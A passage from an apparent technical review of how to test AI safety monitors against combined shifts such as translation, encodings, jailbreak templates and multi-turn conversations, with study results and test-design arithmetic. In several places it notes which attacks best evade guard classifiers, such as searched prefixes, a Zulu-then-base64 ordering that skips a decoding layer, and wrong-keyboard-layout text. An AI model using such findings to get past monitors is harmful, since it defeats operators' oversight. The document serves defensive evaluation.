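This may be because the monitor and the protected model respond to the same signs of harm. The model refuses a blunt request and the monitor scores it high, while a request subtle enough to get past the model's training also gets a low score. Mishra and colleagues found further evidence of this in 15 models. At the same false alarm rate, monitors that read activations just before the model's reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. But the monitors' advantage depended on how closely their scores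 tracked the model's refusals, and part of it came from refusals that the researchers' keyword search had missed. A separate text classifier may have less of this problem. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, the internal score usually ranked successful attacks below failed ones (AUROC 0.220), while Llama Guard 3's score for the prompt was unrelated to success (AUROC 0.507).

The experiment's main weakness is its small size. Only four of the 27 successful attacks were flagged, so a 95% confidence interval for recall on successful attacks runs from about 6% to 32%. The difference between the two recall rates is somewhere between 9 and 45 percentage points. The result also depends on the model. On Mistral 7B, which answered 68% of the harmful requests even in plain form, the same score was almost unrelated to success.

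It is also unclear how many attacks really succeeded. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, counted only 14 successes, all among Llama Guard's 27. Cohen's kappa between the two judges was 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The score's AUROC for predicting success was 0.220 under both, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the reversal. But it can greatly change the measured success rate, which for one automated attack was 52% under Llama Guard and 7% under Qwen3.

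Ordinary recall is still worth reporting because attackers often fail several times before they succeed, and an operator who reviews flagged accounts might catch them during those failures. Recall on successful attacks matters more if the operator uses the monitor to block individual answers.

### Do stacked changes ruin the answer?

A sceptic might object that combined shifts are mostly harmless in practice. Once someone has translated, encoded and disguised a request, the model may answer it badly, if it answers at all. If so, a monitor that misses such requests misses little of importance.

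Nikolić and colleagues gave this objection its best-known support. Because it is hard to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, they made models refuse questions with known answers, in biology and maths, and then jailbroke them. They defined the jailbreak tax as

(baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

and counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. A model that falls from 90% accuracy to 45% has therefore paid a tax of 50%. The tax was as high as 92% in maths, and larger models did not pay less. It also varied widely between attacks with similar success rates. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance cost little accuracy, while attacks in which another language model rewrites the request cost the most.

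Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic came to nearly the opposite conclusion a year later. They tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five biology benchmarks. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when set to think as long as possible. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 17 use at least two kinds of technique, such as a cipher and a persona, so the results bear directly on combined shifts. Much of the weaker models' accuracy loss came from failing to decode the ciphers. Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 could not.

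The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Nikolić and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all much weaker than Opus 4.6. Their largest losses came from rewriting attacks, which Zhu and colleagues did not include. A rewrite can damage the question as well as the model's reasoning, and Nikolić and colleagues tried to limit this by telling the rewriting model to leave the question alone. Zhu and colleagues also gave the attacker more help by trying ten ways of asking each question and keeping the best result. That seems a fair model of a determined attacker, but not of somebody who copies a template from a forum.

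The objection still partly holds for difficult tasks. The loss tended to increase with the number of tokens a jailbreak added. Even Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking fell from 97.0% to 73.2% on questions about cloning DNA, although it lost at most about five points on each of the other four benchmarks. In a preliminary test of AI agents doing longer biology tasks, nine jailbreaks reduced scores by an average of 40%. The agents were supposed to work in cipher but often reverted to plain text, so an attacker with a better method might lose less performance.

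However, the danger a jailbroken model poses depends on its starting performance as well as the percentage it loses. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that a combined attack makes a strong model harmless, and should measure the loss for the particular model, task and combination. The combinations that reduce accuracy the most also aren't necessarily the ones that best evade a monitor. Zhu and colleagues tested Anthropic's deployed classifier on 25 harmful biology prompts across three models. One elaborate cipher got past the classifier 52% to 92% of the time and reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, while a prefix found by automated search got past it 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

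### Scoring cases the model can't read

Suppose a tester builds 200 harmful cases for one cell and checks them all. In this invented example, the monitor and the protected model give these results:

| Harmful cases | Number | Flagged by the monitor | Real help from the model, without the monitor | Flagged among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning lost | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Meaning kept, model can't read it | 60 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
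| Meaning kept, model can read it | 120 | 72 | 30 | 9 |

The tester should leave the 20 cases that lost their meaning out of every rate, because they are no longer harmful requests. It is harder to decide whether to count the 60 unreadable cases. The monitor's recall is 43% (78 of 180) if they are included and 60% (72 of 120) if they are not. The lower figure understates the monitor's performance on the current system, since most of the extra misses could not have led to harm. But those misses could become dangerous if the operator switches to a model that can read those cases.

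Unreadable cases distort the whole system's results in the other direction. With the monitor in place, 21 attacks get real help, which is 12% of the 180 valid requests but 18% of the 120 readable ones. A tester could push the attack success rate close to zero by adding enough unreadable cases, without making the system any safer.

The main figures are therefore fairest when they cover only readable cases, with the number of unreadable cases and the monitor's recall on them reported separately. The tester should split the false positive rate the same way, using benign cases with the same shifts, and should repeat the readability check whenever the protected model changes. Chains of encodings are the most likely to fail this check, which is why FAR.AI allowed only one text or media transformation per case.

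A test case still counts as readable if the model understands the request but gets the answer wrong, and the tester records the attack as a failure. If the answer is encoded, the tester has to decode it before judging it, as Li and colleagues did.

The count of successes will still contain errors. Timm and colleagues counted a success only when three automated evaluators agreed, and compared the results with 600 human labels. The evaluators counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At those rates, the 30 successes in the example would correspond to about 37 real ones, and the monitor's recall on the missed ones would be unknown. People could check a sample of the apparent failures for missed successes and see whether the monitor tends to miss them too.

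## Deciding which combinations to run

Testers can rarely run every combination of shifts, and the combinations they choose determine which questions they can answer. Some selections are good for finding failures, some for measuring how two shifts interact, and some for estimating how common failures are.

Suppose a tester wants to cover four shifts with three settings each, counting the baseline as a setting:

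- language: English, French or Swahili;
- encoding: none, look-alike characters or base64;
- framing: none, role-play or a jailbreak template;
- number of turns: one, three or ten.

This gives 3⁴ = 81 cells: the baseline, 8 isolated shifts, 24 combinations of two shifts, 32 of three and 16 of four. The table compares five ways to choose which cells to run, with 100 harmful and 1,000 benign cases per cell.

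| Cells to run | Cells | Cases | What the tester can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and isolated shifts | 9 | 9,900 | The effect of each shift alone |
| A set that includes every pair of settings | 9 | 9,900 | Average effects, if no shifts interact |
| A set that includes every triple of settings | 27 | 29,700 | Average effects and some two-shift interactions, if no three shifts interact |
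| Every cell with at most two shifts | 33 | 36,300 | All two-shift interactions, with the other shifts at baseline |
| All cells | 81 | 89,100 | All interactions |

Testing four shifts one at a time takes nine cells, and nine cells can also cover every pair of settings. A developer who has the resources to run isolated tests can therefore run some combined ones.

### Full and fractional factorial designs

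In a full factorial design, the tester measures all 81 cells, so no result depends on a prediction rule. This design suits a test when there are few shifts, software can apply most of them, and the decision depends on the worst cell. The results still cover only the chosen settings. For example, recall in Swahili may be a poor guide to recall in Yoruba.

A fractional factorial design uses a balanced subset of the cells. This one has nine:

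| Cell | Language | Encoding | Framing | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | None | None | One |
| 2 | English | Look-alikes | Role-play | Three |
| 3 | English | Base64 | Template | Ten |
| 4 | French | None | Role-play | Ten |
| 5 | French | Look-alikes | Template | One |
| 6 | French | Base64 | None | Three |
| 7 | Swahili | None | Template | Three |
| 8 | Swahili | Look-alikes | None | Ten |
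| 9 | Swahili | Base64 | Role-play | One |

There are six ways to choose two of the four shifts and nine pairs of settings for each, making 54 pairs. Each cell contains six pairs, so covering all 54 takes at least nine cells, and this set of nine includes every pair exactly once. However, every cell except the baseline contains three shifts, so Swahili never appears alone or with only base64.

This makes the results easy to misread. Suppose the monitor's recall is 30% whenever Swahili and base64 occur together and 90% otherwise. Only cell 9 has that pair, so its recall is 30% and the other eight cells have 90%. If the tester averages the results by setting, Swahili, base64, role-play and single-turn conversations each get 70%, even though role-play has no effect on this monitor and a single turn is the baseline. Adding up the average effects would also predict 70% recall for requests in Swahili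 and base64 over three turns with no framing, which is 40 points above the true figure of 30%.

Statisticians call this problem aliasing. The tester can resolve it by running four more cells, each changing one setting in cell 9. Recall returns to 90% when the tester replaces Swahili with English or removes the encoding, but stays at 30% when the tester removes the role-play or uses three turns. The failure therefore comes from the combination of Swahili and the encoding, and the tester has found this with 13 cells instead of 81.

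The nine cells include only 36 of the 108 possible triples of settings, so they would miss two-thirds of the failures that occur only under one particular triple. A 27-cell design includes every triple once, but it can't separate all the two-shift interactions because the overall average, the average effects and those interactions make 33 unknowns, more than the number of cells. Running the 33 cells with at most two shifts measures each of these interactions directly, but you would still have to predict the results for every combination of three or four shifts.

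Balanced designs become hard to build when there are many shifts with different numbers of settings. Software testers often use covering arrays instead, which include every pair, triple or larger group of settings at least once but needn't be balanced. The number of tests grows slowly as inputs are added. Twenty inputs with ten possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations, but *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) estimates that an array covering every group of four values needs only about 20,000 tests. Its rule of thumb is that covering every group of n inputs with v values each takes at least vⁿ tests, which gives the 9 and 27 cells above.

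### Do monitors fail like ordinary software?

The case for covering arrays rests on evidence that most software failures depend on only a few conditions at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier findings on other software. Testing every pair of settings would have caught 97% of the failures in 109 medical-device recalls that had enough detail, and no failure needed more than four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six.

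The US standards agency NIST's guide *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. It concludes that covering every group of four to six settings can be "effectively exhaustive". NIST (2016) reported that nobody had yet found a failure involving more than six settings. NIST also proposes covering combinations of inputs when testing neural networks, because the usual measures of how much of a program's structure the tests exercise don't apply to them.

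There are good reasons to doubt that the rule holds for learned monitors. An ordinary program often fails because of a specific condition in its code, such as an altitude of zero together with a volume below 2.2, and programmers probably write few conditions with many parts. Developers use machine learning where such conditions are hard to write, as Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out. A learned monitor combines many pieces of evidence into a score, and each shift may remove some of that evidence. In the earlier threshold model, the stronger monitor lost almost no recall under one shift but most of it under three.

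Kuhn and colleagues also limit their conclusion to software whose inputs take a small number of distinct values, or fall into groups that the software treats alike. Bassani and Sanchez found that rewording a jailbreak template can be enough to get past a guardrail, so "jailbreak template" isn't such a group. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and a ten-turn conversation is such a sequence. Finally, a single run often exposes a software fault, but a monitor misses some share of the cases in a cell, so each cell needs many cases.

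Covering arrays showed little benefit in a test of language models by Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (*STELLAR*, 2026). They described harmful requests by features such as topic, politeness, slang, persuasion and spelling errors. One language model wrote a request for each combination of features, and another judged whether the answer was unsafe. They gave each method two hours on each of six protected models. An array covering every group of four features found about as many failures as random sampling. ASTRAL, an older tool that also aims for coverage, beat both on only two of the six models.

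STELLAR uses evolutionary search. It starts with 20 random combinations, keeps those that produce the least safe answers, swaps features between them, makes a few random changes and repeats. On average, its tests caused failures 2.2 times as often as those of the best competing method. This approach should also suit monitors, because the search can select directly for harmful requests that the monitor gives low scores.

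However, a tester can't use search results to estimate how often a system fails. GPT-5 Chat failed 27% of STELLAR's tests, but only because the search had concentrated on combinations that were already causing problems. A search can also keep finding similar failures. When Sorokin and colleagues grouped all the failures by similarity, those found by STELLAR covered 98% of the groups on GPT-5 Chat, slightly more than random sampling. On Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, they covered 82%, compared with 92% for random sampling.

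### Which cells to run first

A tester who may run out of time or money should run the most useful combinations first. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) used a complete set of results to compare several orders for running combinations. Instead of monitors, they tested four models that answer questions about photographs. They applied five kinds of change to the photographs and five to the questions, each at four strengths, which gave 400 combined conditions for each of 1,500 questions.

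Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 of the questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 isolated changes. It failed on 28.7% of these questions under at least one combined change, but it failed only 0.5% of all the combined tests on them. An operator concerned about natural shifts might care more about the 0.5%, while the 28.7% is closer to the risk from an attacker who can try many variations. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, the model failed at least once more on 97% of the affected questions. But they judged only 57 of the 71 failures from the study that they reviewed by hand to be valid, so the true share of affected questions is probably somewhat lower than 28.7%.

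They then measured how many of the affected questions a tester would find with only 25 combined tests per question:

| Order of tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs of settings | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that failed most often on the other three models | 80% | 80% |

The covering array did better than random sampling but worse than testing the strongest changes first. Wan and Wang tried 64 arrays, and even the best one found fewer affected questions than the strongest-first order. However, testing only at maximum strength would miss some failures. Among questions that passed all 25 combinations at that strength, 14% on Qwen2.5-VL and 11% on Qwen3-VL failed under a weaker combination.

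The results from other models were the best guide, and a monitor's developer may have similar results from earlier versions. Wan and Wang estimate that collecting such results from scratch would take at least 62,000 model calls, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 to test a new model on 300 questions once they exist. Collecting them is worthwhile mainly for developers who release new versions regularly.

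Studies of protected models give little reason to assume that the cases with the most techniques are the most dangerous. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 techniques on three models and found that most pairs did no better than their parts, although a few did. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) found that random sequences of text transformations worked about as well as single ones.

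The best order is different if the aim is to predict recall in untested combinations. Arif and colleagues trained their prediction model on equal numbers of tests, chosen either at random from all combinations or by taking single changes first and then pairs. Predictions were consistently more accurate when the simpler combinations came first. With four changes at five strengths each, the baseline, single changes and pairs make up 171 of the 1,296 combinations. This doesn't conflict with Wan and Wang's results, because Arif and colleagues wanted accurate estimates across the whole set, while Wan and Wang wanted to find failures quickly.

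Arif and colleagues also show how quickly the number of tests grows if the order of the changes matters. Their 216 combinations of three changes become 916 when each order is counted separately. A tester can avoid most of this growth by choosing one sensible order in advance.

### Random and expert choice in FAR.AI's study

When there are too many combinations to list, a tester can draw some at random or ask an expert to choose. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI did both in July 2026. Their 67 jailbreak components consist of 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 transformations of the text or its medium, and 6 follow-up messages. Each attack has one core strategy, any number of compatible additions, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up message. These rules allow more than 100 million attacks.

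The random pool had 1,000 variants, spread evenly across the core strategies, with everything else chosen at random. One experienced red-teamer built another 500, also spread evenly, using the additions, transformations and follow-ups that had worked well in the past.

Running all 1,500 variants on all 360 harmful requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per system. Timm and colleagues used three stages instead, and judged each variant separately for each system and each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

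| Stage | Requests per subject | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage took only 60,000 attempts per system and should have lost few good variants. A variant that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight requests. One that works on 20% has about a 6% chance, so the first stage removes most of the weak variants.

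A variant that passed the last stage in at least one subject counted as a universal jailbreak. The numbers differed greatly between systems:

| System | Random pool (1,000) | Expert pool (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The random pool can be used to estimate the share of all possible variants that are universal jailbreaks, which for Grok 4.5 is probably between 5% and 8%. The expert pool can't be used for this because the red-teamer chose variants that were likely to work. It is a better guide to what a knowledgeable attacker could do, although it reflects only one person's experience.

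Timm and colleagues argue that the expert exploited the same weaknesses as random search, but more effectively. Across the ten pairings of Grok and Gemini with the five subjects, the success rates of the two pools had a rank correlation of 0.93. This is good evidence that the same subjects were easy for both pools, but weaker evidence about which combinations of techniques caused the failures, because each success rate averages over hundreds of variants.

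### What zero failures in 1,000 can rule out

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in either pool. If a share p of all variants were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a tester who finds none can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of variants gives about the same limit.

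In a set of 100 million variants, a share of 0.3% would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The bound is also much weaker for any particular kind of attack. Each core strategy appeared in about 43 random variants, and zero successes in 43 rules out only shares above about 7%. Each pairing of core strategy and transformation appeared in two or three variants on average, which is too few to say much about it. The expert's 500 failures are encouraging, but they don't tighten the bound because they weren't a random sample.

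The bound also applies only to variants that would have passed FAR.AI's test, which was stricter than its 75% threshold suggests. The automated evaluators missed nearly a quarter of real successes, so if their errors were spread evenly, a variant would need a real success rate of about 98% to pass. In biology, they missed a third of real successes, so even a variant that always worked would have scored about 67% on average and failed. Random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four systems, perhaps partly because of these errors. Success was still possible, since the expert pool included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3.

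The zeros for Claude and GPT are more convincing than the one for biology. People labelled 100 attempts against each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real successes, so the evaluators had not missed any in those attempts. The results may not apply to the newer models both companies have since released.

### What FAR.AI's results leave open for monitors

FAR.AI sent its attacks to each company's public API, so the results describe whole deployed systems. An attack might have failed because a monitor blocked it, the model refused it, or the model didn't understand it. Testing a monitor this way would require its scores for each attempt. The study also left out attackers who search for working attacks against a live target. Each variant had at most one transformation, so the study never combined a translation with an encoding.

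The results for individual components are marginal lifts: the success rate of the random variants that include a component, minus the success rate of those that don't. This is a sensible way to rank 67 components, but it averages over everything else in the variant. Suppose a false claim of authority raises the success rate by 10 points when there is also a persona and lowers it by 10 points when there isn't. If half the variants have a persona, the claim's lift is zero, and a tester who dropped components with no lift would drop it even though it is dangerous in combination with a persona.

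The same data could be used to look for some interactions. For two components A and B, the interaction in percentage points is

(success with both − success with A only) − (success with B only − success with neither)

where each rate is an average over the random variants of that type. If each addition appears in about half of the 1,000 variants, each of the four groups has about 250, which should be enough to detect a large interaction. With 21 additions there are 210 pairs to check, so some will look large by chance, and the tester should confirm them with new variants.

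### Screening a monitor's cells

A tester could apply the same staged approach to the 81 cells. The first stage might use 20 harmful cases per cell, or 1,620 in total, and advance any cell in which the monitor misses at least four. A cell with a true miss rate of 40% would advance 98% of the time, and one with a miss rate of 10% would advance 13% of the time. The next stage should use new cases, because some cells will have advanced by chance, and their first-stage results will overstate the monitor's miss rate.

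Cells that don't advance haven't passed the test, because with these numbers a cell with a true miss rate of 20% would be dropped 41% of the time. The tester can check for wrongly dropped cells by fully testing a few of the dropped cells, chosen at random. If several have unacceptable recall, the first stage was too small or its pass mark was wrong.

The first stage also needs benign cases. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B flagged almost everything written in look-alike characters, so a screen based only on misses would drop that cell as safe. Twenty benign prompts would be enough to reveal the false alarms.

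## Monitors facing another language, an encoding and a jailbreak together

A complete test of a language, an encoding and a jailbreak has eight conditions: the baseline, each shift alone, the three pairs, and all three together. No published monitor test appears to report all eight. Several report two or three, which is enough to reveal serious failures but usually not enough to show whether a combination is worse than expected from the individual shifts.

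### Jailbreaks in Southeast Asian languages

*SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) tested monitors on 266,444 prompts in English and nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Lao and Burmese. The table shows the recall of two of the monitors.

| Harmful requests | Llama Guard 3 8B | OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, in English | 58.78% | 59.74% |
| Plain, in the nine other languages | 49.63% | 29.40% |
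| With a jailbreak, in English | not reported | not reported |
| With a jailbreak, in all ten languages | 41.02% | 21.91% |

Shan and Yang report drops of 18 and 38 points from the first row to the last, but the last row both changes the language and adds a jailbreak. Language alone lowered Llama Guard's recall by 9 points and the moderation tool's by 30. Nobody can calculate the interaction between language and jailbreak without the third row. Shan and Yang have the data for that row, because a tenth of the jailbreak prompts were in English, but they pooled these with the rest.

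The underlying requests also differ, because the plain ones come from BeaverTails, a public collection, and the jailbroken ones from four other collections. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same version of Llama Guard on plain English requests from those four collections and measured a recall of 81.64%. If SEALGuard's jailbroken requests were about as easy to detect in plain English, the two shifts together lowered Llama Guard's recall by about 41 points instead of 18.

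The same study allows a rough guess at the missing row. Yang and colleagues applied ten attacks to every request, and SEALGuard used nine of them. Without the tenth, base64, recall on English jailbreaks averages about 64% for Llama Guard and 43% for the moderation tool. Combining these figures with the language losses in the table gives predictions for the last row:

| | Llama Guard 3 8B | OpenAI's moderation tool |
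|---|---|---|
| Addition | 54% | 13% |
| Multiplication | 54% | 21% |
| Measured | 41% | 22% |

Both rules overestimated Llama Guard's recall by about 13 points, as they would if the two shifts reinforced each other. For the moderation tool, multiplication was nearly exact and addition underestimated recall. These results are weak evidence of an interaction, because the estimates combine the language loss from one set of requests with the jailbreak loss from another, and SEALGuard may have used a different mix of attacks.

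The order of the changes causes another problem. Shan and Yang applied SEALGuard's nine attacks, which include a letter-shifting cipher and translation into Zulu, before running all the prompts through Google Translate. This works for a role-play, which becomes a role-play in Thai. But a translator can't recognise the words in a ciphered request, and translating a Zulu request into Thai just produces a Thai request. So some of the "multilingual jailbreak" cases probably don't combine a jailbreak with another language.

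Over the whole test, a third monitor, Llama Guard 3 1B, did no better than flagging prompts at random. Its recall was about 45% on plain English requests, on plain requests in the other languages and on the jailbreaks, but only 36% of its flags were correct, the same as the share of prompts that were harmful. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 46%, so the steady recall doesn't show that the monitor was robust to either shift.

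### Encodings, alone and in another language

Among the shifts tested alone, encoding hurt Llama Guard 3 8B the most. Yang and colleagues measured recall of 2.55% on English requests in base64 and 4.84% on those in the letter-shifting cipher, compared with 32.73% on Zulu translations. They then added a layer that decodes or translates each request before it reaches the classifier, and fine-tuned the classifier on jailbreaks. Recall rose to 98.74% on base64, 84.91% on the cipher and 76.33% on Zulu.

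Those three scores may not carry over to a request that combines two of the changes. In the published algorithm, the layer first tries to decode the request as base64 and checks the language only if that fails. If a request were translated into Zulu and then encoded in base64, the layer would decode it and pass on the Zulu text without translating it. The fine-tuned classifier might still flag the request, since its training data included Zulu. But all of that training data was harmful, so the classifier might also flag harmless Zulu. Yang and colleagues measured false positives only on plain English prompts and acknowledge that harmless encoded or foreign-language text could cause problems.

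The closest test of language with encoding is in Russian. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, took 345 harmful and 450 benign Russian requests and altered each in up to eight ways. Some alterations were reversible encodings, such as writing Russian in Latin letters or typing it with the keyboard set to English. Others were milder, such as changing capital letters. They tested 15 monitors, including their own, HiveTraceGuard-Pro. These are five of the results:

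| Monitor | Missed, plain Russian | Missed, altered Russian | False positives, plain | False positives, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Twelve of the 15 monitors missed more harmful requests after the alterations. The other three, all versions of Llama Guard, missed fewer, but their false positive rates rose. Llama Guard 4 seems to have become more likely to flag altered text, whether or not it was harmful, as Granite Guardian did.

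In the false positive columns, the change looks somewhat larger than it is, because the plain column includes about 3,800 benign prompts that the researchers never altered. HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 1.6% of all the plain prompts, but 5.3% of the 450 that the researchers later altered. The fair comparison for that monitor is therefore between 5.3% before alteration and about 14% after.

Averages over the eight alterations also hide large differences between them. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 30.7% of harmful requests when they were rewritten informally, an alteration it had not seen in training. It wrongly flagged 26.2% of benign requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Russian speakers can easily forget to switch layouts, so this is a natural shift as well as a possible attack.

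An earlier build of the monitor missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed this way, even though its training data included a version of the same encoding that differed from the test version in how it replaced a few Russian letters. After the developers matched the two versions and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. The rebalancing means this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that training on an encoding may not protect a monitor against a slightly different one.

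The test has no English versions of these requests, plain or altered, so it can't show whether the alterations reduce detection more in Russian than in English. The same study also includes 4,417 prompt injections in both languages, which isolates the effect of language on prompts that already contain an attack. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 71% in English and 60% in Russian, but ten of the 15 monitors caught more in Russian. This part had no benign prompts, so some of the ten may flag more Russian text whether or not it contains an attack. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's recall of 99.9% in Russian is also unreliable, because at least 27% of the Russian prompts overlap with its training data.

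### How poor translation distorts a test

Bad translations make a monitor look worse than it is and a protected model look safer than it is. Suppose a tester translates 100 harmful requests and 30 of them lose their meaning. The monitor flags 49 of the 70 good translations and 3 of the 30 bad ones, so its measured recall is 52%, although it is 70% on the requests that are still harmful. The protected model gives harmful help on 28 of the good translations and none of the bad ones, so its measured attack success rate is 28%, although it is 40% on the requests that are still harmful.

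In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found signs of this in seven commercial models. They tested English prompts and Google Translate versions in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. To limit translation errors, they translated each prompt back into English and kept only those that closely matched the original, which left 47 single requests and 55 multi-turn conversations.

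Translation alone no longer worked well as an attack. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the single requests in any language, with a maximum of 17.4% in isiZulu. In an earlier study, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83% of Kiswahili requests. The conversations worked much better, but less so in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the models also gave more irrelevant or nonsensical replies, a pattern that poor translations would produce.

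Marx and Dunaiski then asked people fluent in each language to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves.

| Language | Automated success rate | Human success rate | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 | 21% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 | 29% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 | 2% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 | 26% |
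| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 | 27% |

The paper's conclusion gives different increases, 28.6% for isiXhosa and 30.6% for isiZulu, which match neither the percentage-point nor the relative gains in the table. They are close to the percentage-point gains for the best single translator in each language, which work out at 28.4 and 29.7, so they may come from a version of that comparison. The gains of about 12 points are safer to quote because they average over all the translators.

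This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of translation quality, which Marx and Dunaiski conclude is the critical factor. The success rate rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate, and by slightly less in isiXhosa and isiZulu, so better translation may have added little. The human testers could adapt to the model's replies, which probably helped in every language. The testers also used only three models, leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant in the automated tests. A fairer test would send the machine-translated and corrected versions of the same fixed messages to the same models.

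Some open models are still more vulnerable to translated requests than to English ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares English requests with translated and culturally adapted versions, and pairs harmful requests with benign ones. Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models gave harmful answers to the translated versions 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as to the English originals, but Llama failed most often in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that the safeguards of two models were weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English. Both results concern the models themselves, not the monitors that protect them.

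A monitor's good results can also depend on the translation software. The monitor that Shan and Yang built, also called SEALGuard, had a recall of 97% over all harmful prompts and above 95% on every type of jailbreak. They trained it on 5% of the same collection, with the same attacks and translation software. It might do worse on requests written by native speakers, who use slang and mix languages.

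### Missing information or a badly placed threshold

If a monitor can't separate harmful from benign requests in another language, the operator needs better training data or a different monitor. If only the threshold is wrong, a few labelled examples may be enough to correct it.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, describe a text classifier that failed badly outside its training language. They tested it on 30 jailbreaks and 30 benign prompts, each in English and ten other languages, and had people check the translations. After training only on English, the classifier caught 35 of the 330 jailbreaks (10.6%). If it caught all 30 in English, it caught only five of the 300 translated ones. A version of the same small language model without the training objective that Jiang and colleagues had added caught 47.3%.

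Adding translated examples to the training data largely solved the problem:

| Training data | Recall | Estimated false positives, out of 330 |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 10.6% | 1 |
| Unfiltered translations | 98.5% | 17 |
| Translations checked for meaning and effect | 97.3% | 1 |

To pass the second check, a translated jailbreak had to obtain a harmful answer from a model. Filtering seems to have removed most false positives with little loss of recall, but the benefit is probably smaller than it appears because the last row shows the best of five training runs. The five runs averaged 98.0% precision and 96.6% recall, which implies six or seven false positives.

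The classifier also worked on languages left out of its training. Its recall on these ranged from 83% in Burmese to 100% in Urdu and Javanese, although each figure comes from only 30 jailbreaks. General-purpose models did well without extra training. When asked whether each prompt was safe, GPT-5 caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 9% of the benign prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 28.5%. Jiang and colleagues tested no plain harmful requests, so their results don't show whether the detectors recognised harm or just the style of a jailbreak.

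Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked inside three open models for the cause of these failures, using plain harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Amharic and Yoruba. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the languages with little training text, so the low refusal rate for harmful requests wasn't a general failure to respond sensibly.

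The researchers then built an activation probe by averaging a model's activations on harmful requests in ten widely used languages and subtracting the average for harmless requests. They scored new requests by how far their activations pointed in the resulting direction. The probe's AUROC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including several in which the models often failed to refuse. Harmful requests in the low-resource languages still tended to score above harmless ones, but their scores were lower overall, so a threshold set on the widely used languages could miss them. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the new language often improved the threshold considerably.

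Even when the probe detected a harmful request, the model sometimes answered it. Aziz and colleagues used an improved version of the probe to decide when to push a model's activations towards refusal. Of the harmful requests that the model still answered, the probe had missed 93.7% on Gemma 2 9B but only 32.2% on Qwen2.5 7B. It had detected the other 67.8% on Qwen, but the push failed to make the model refuse. An operator who blocked detected requests instead of steering the model would have stopped those too.

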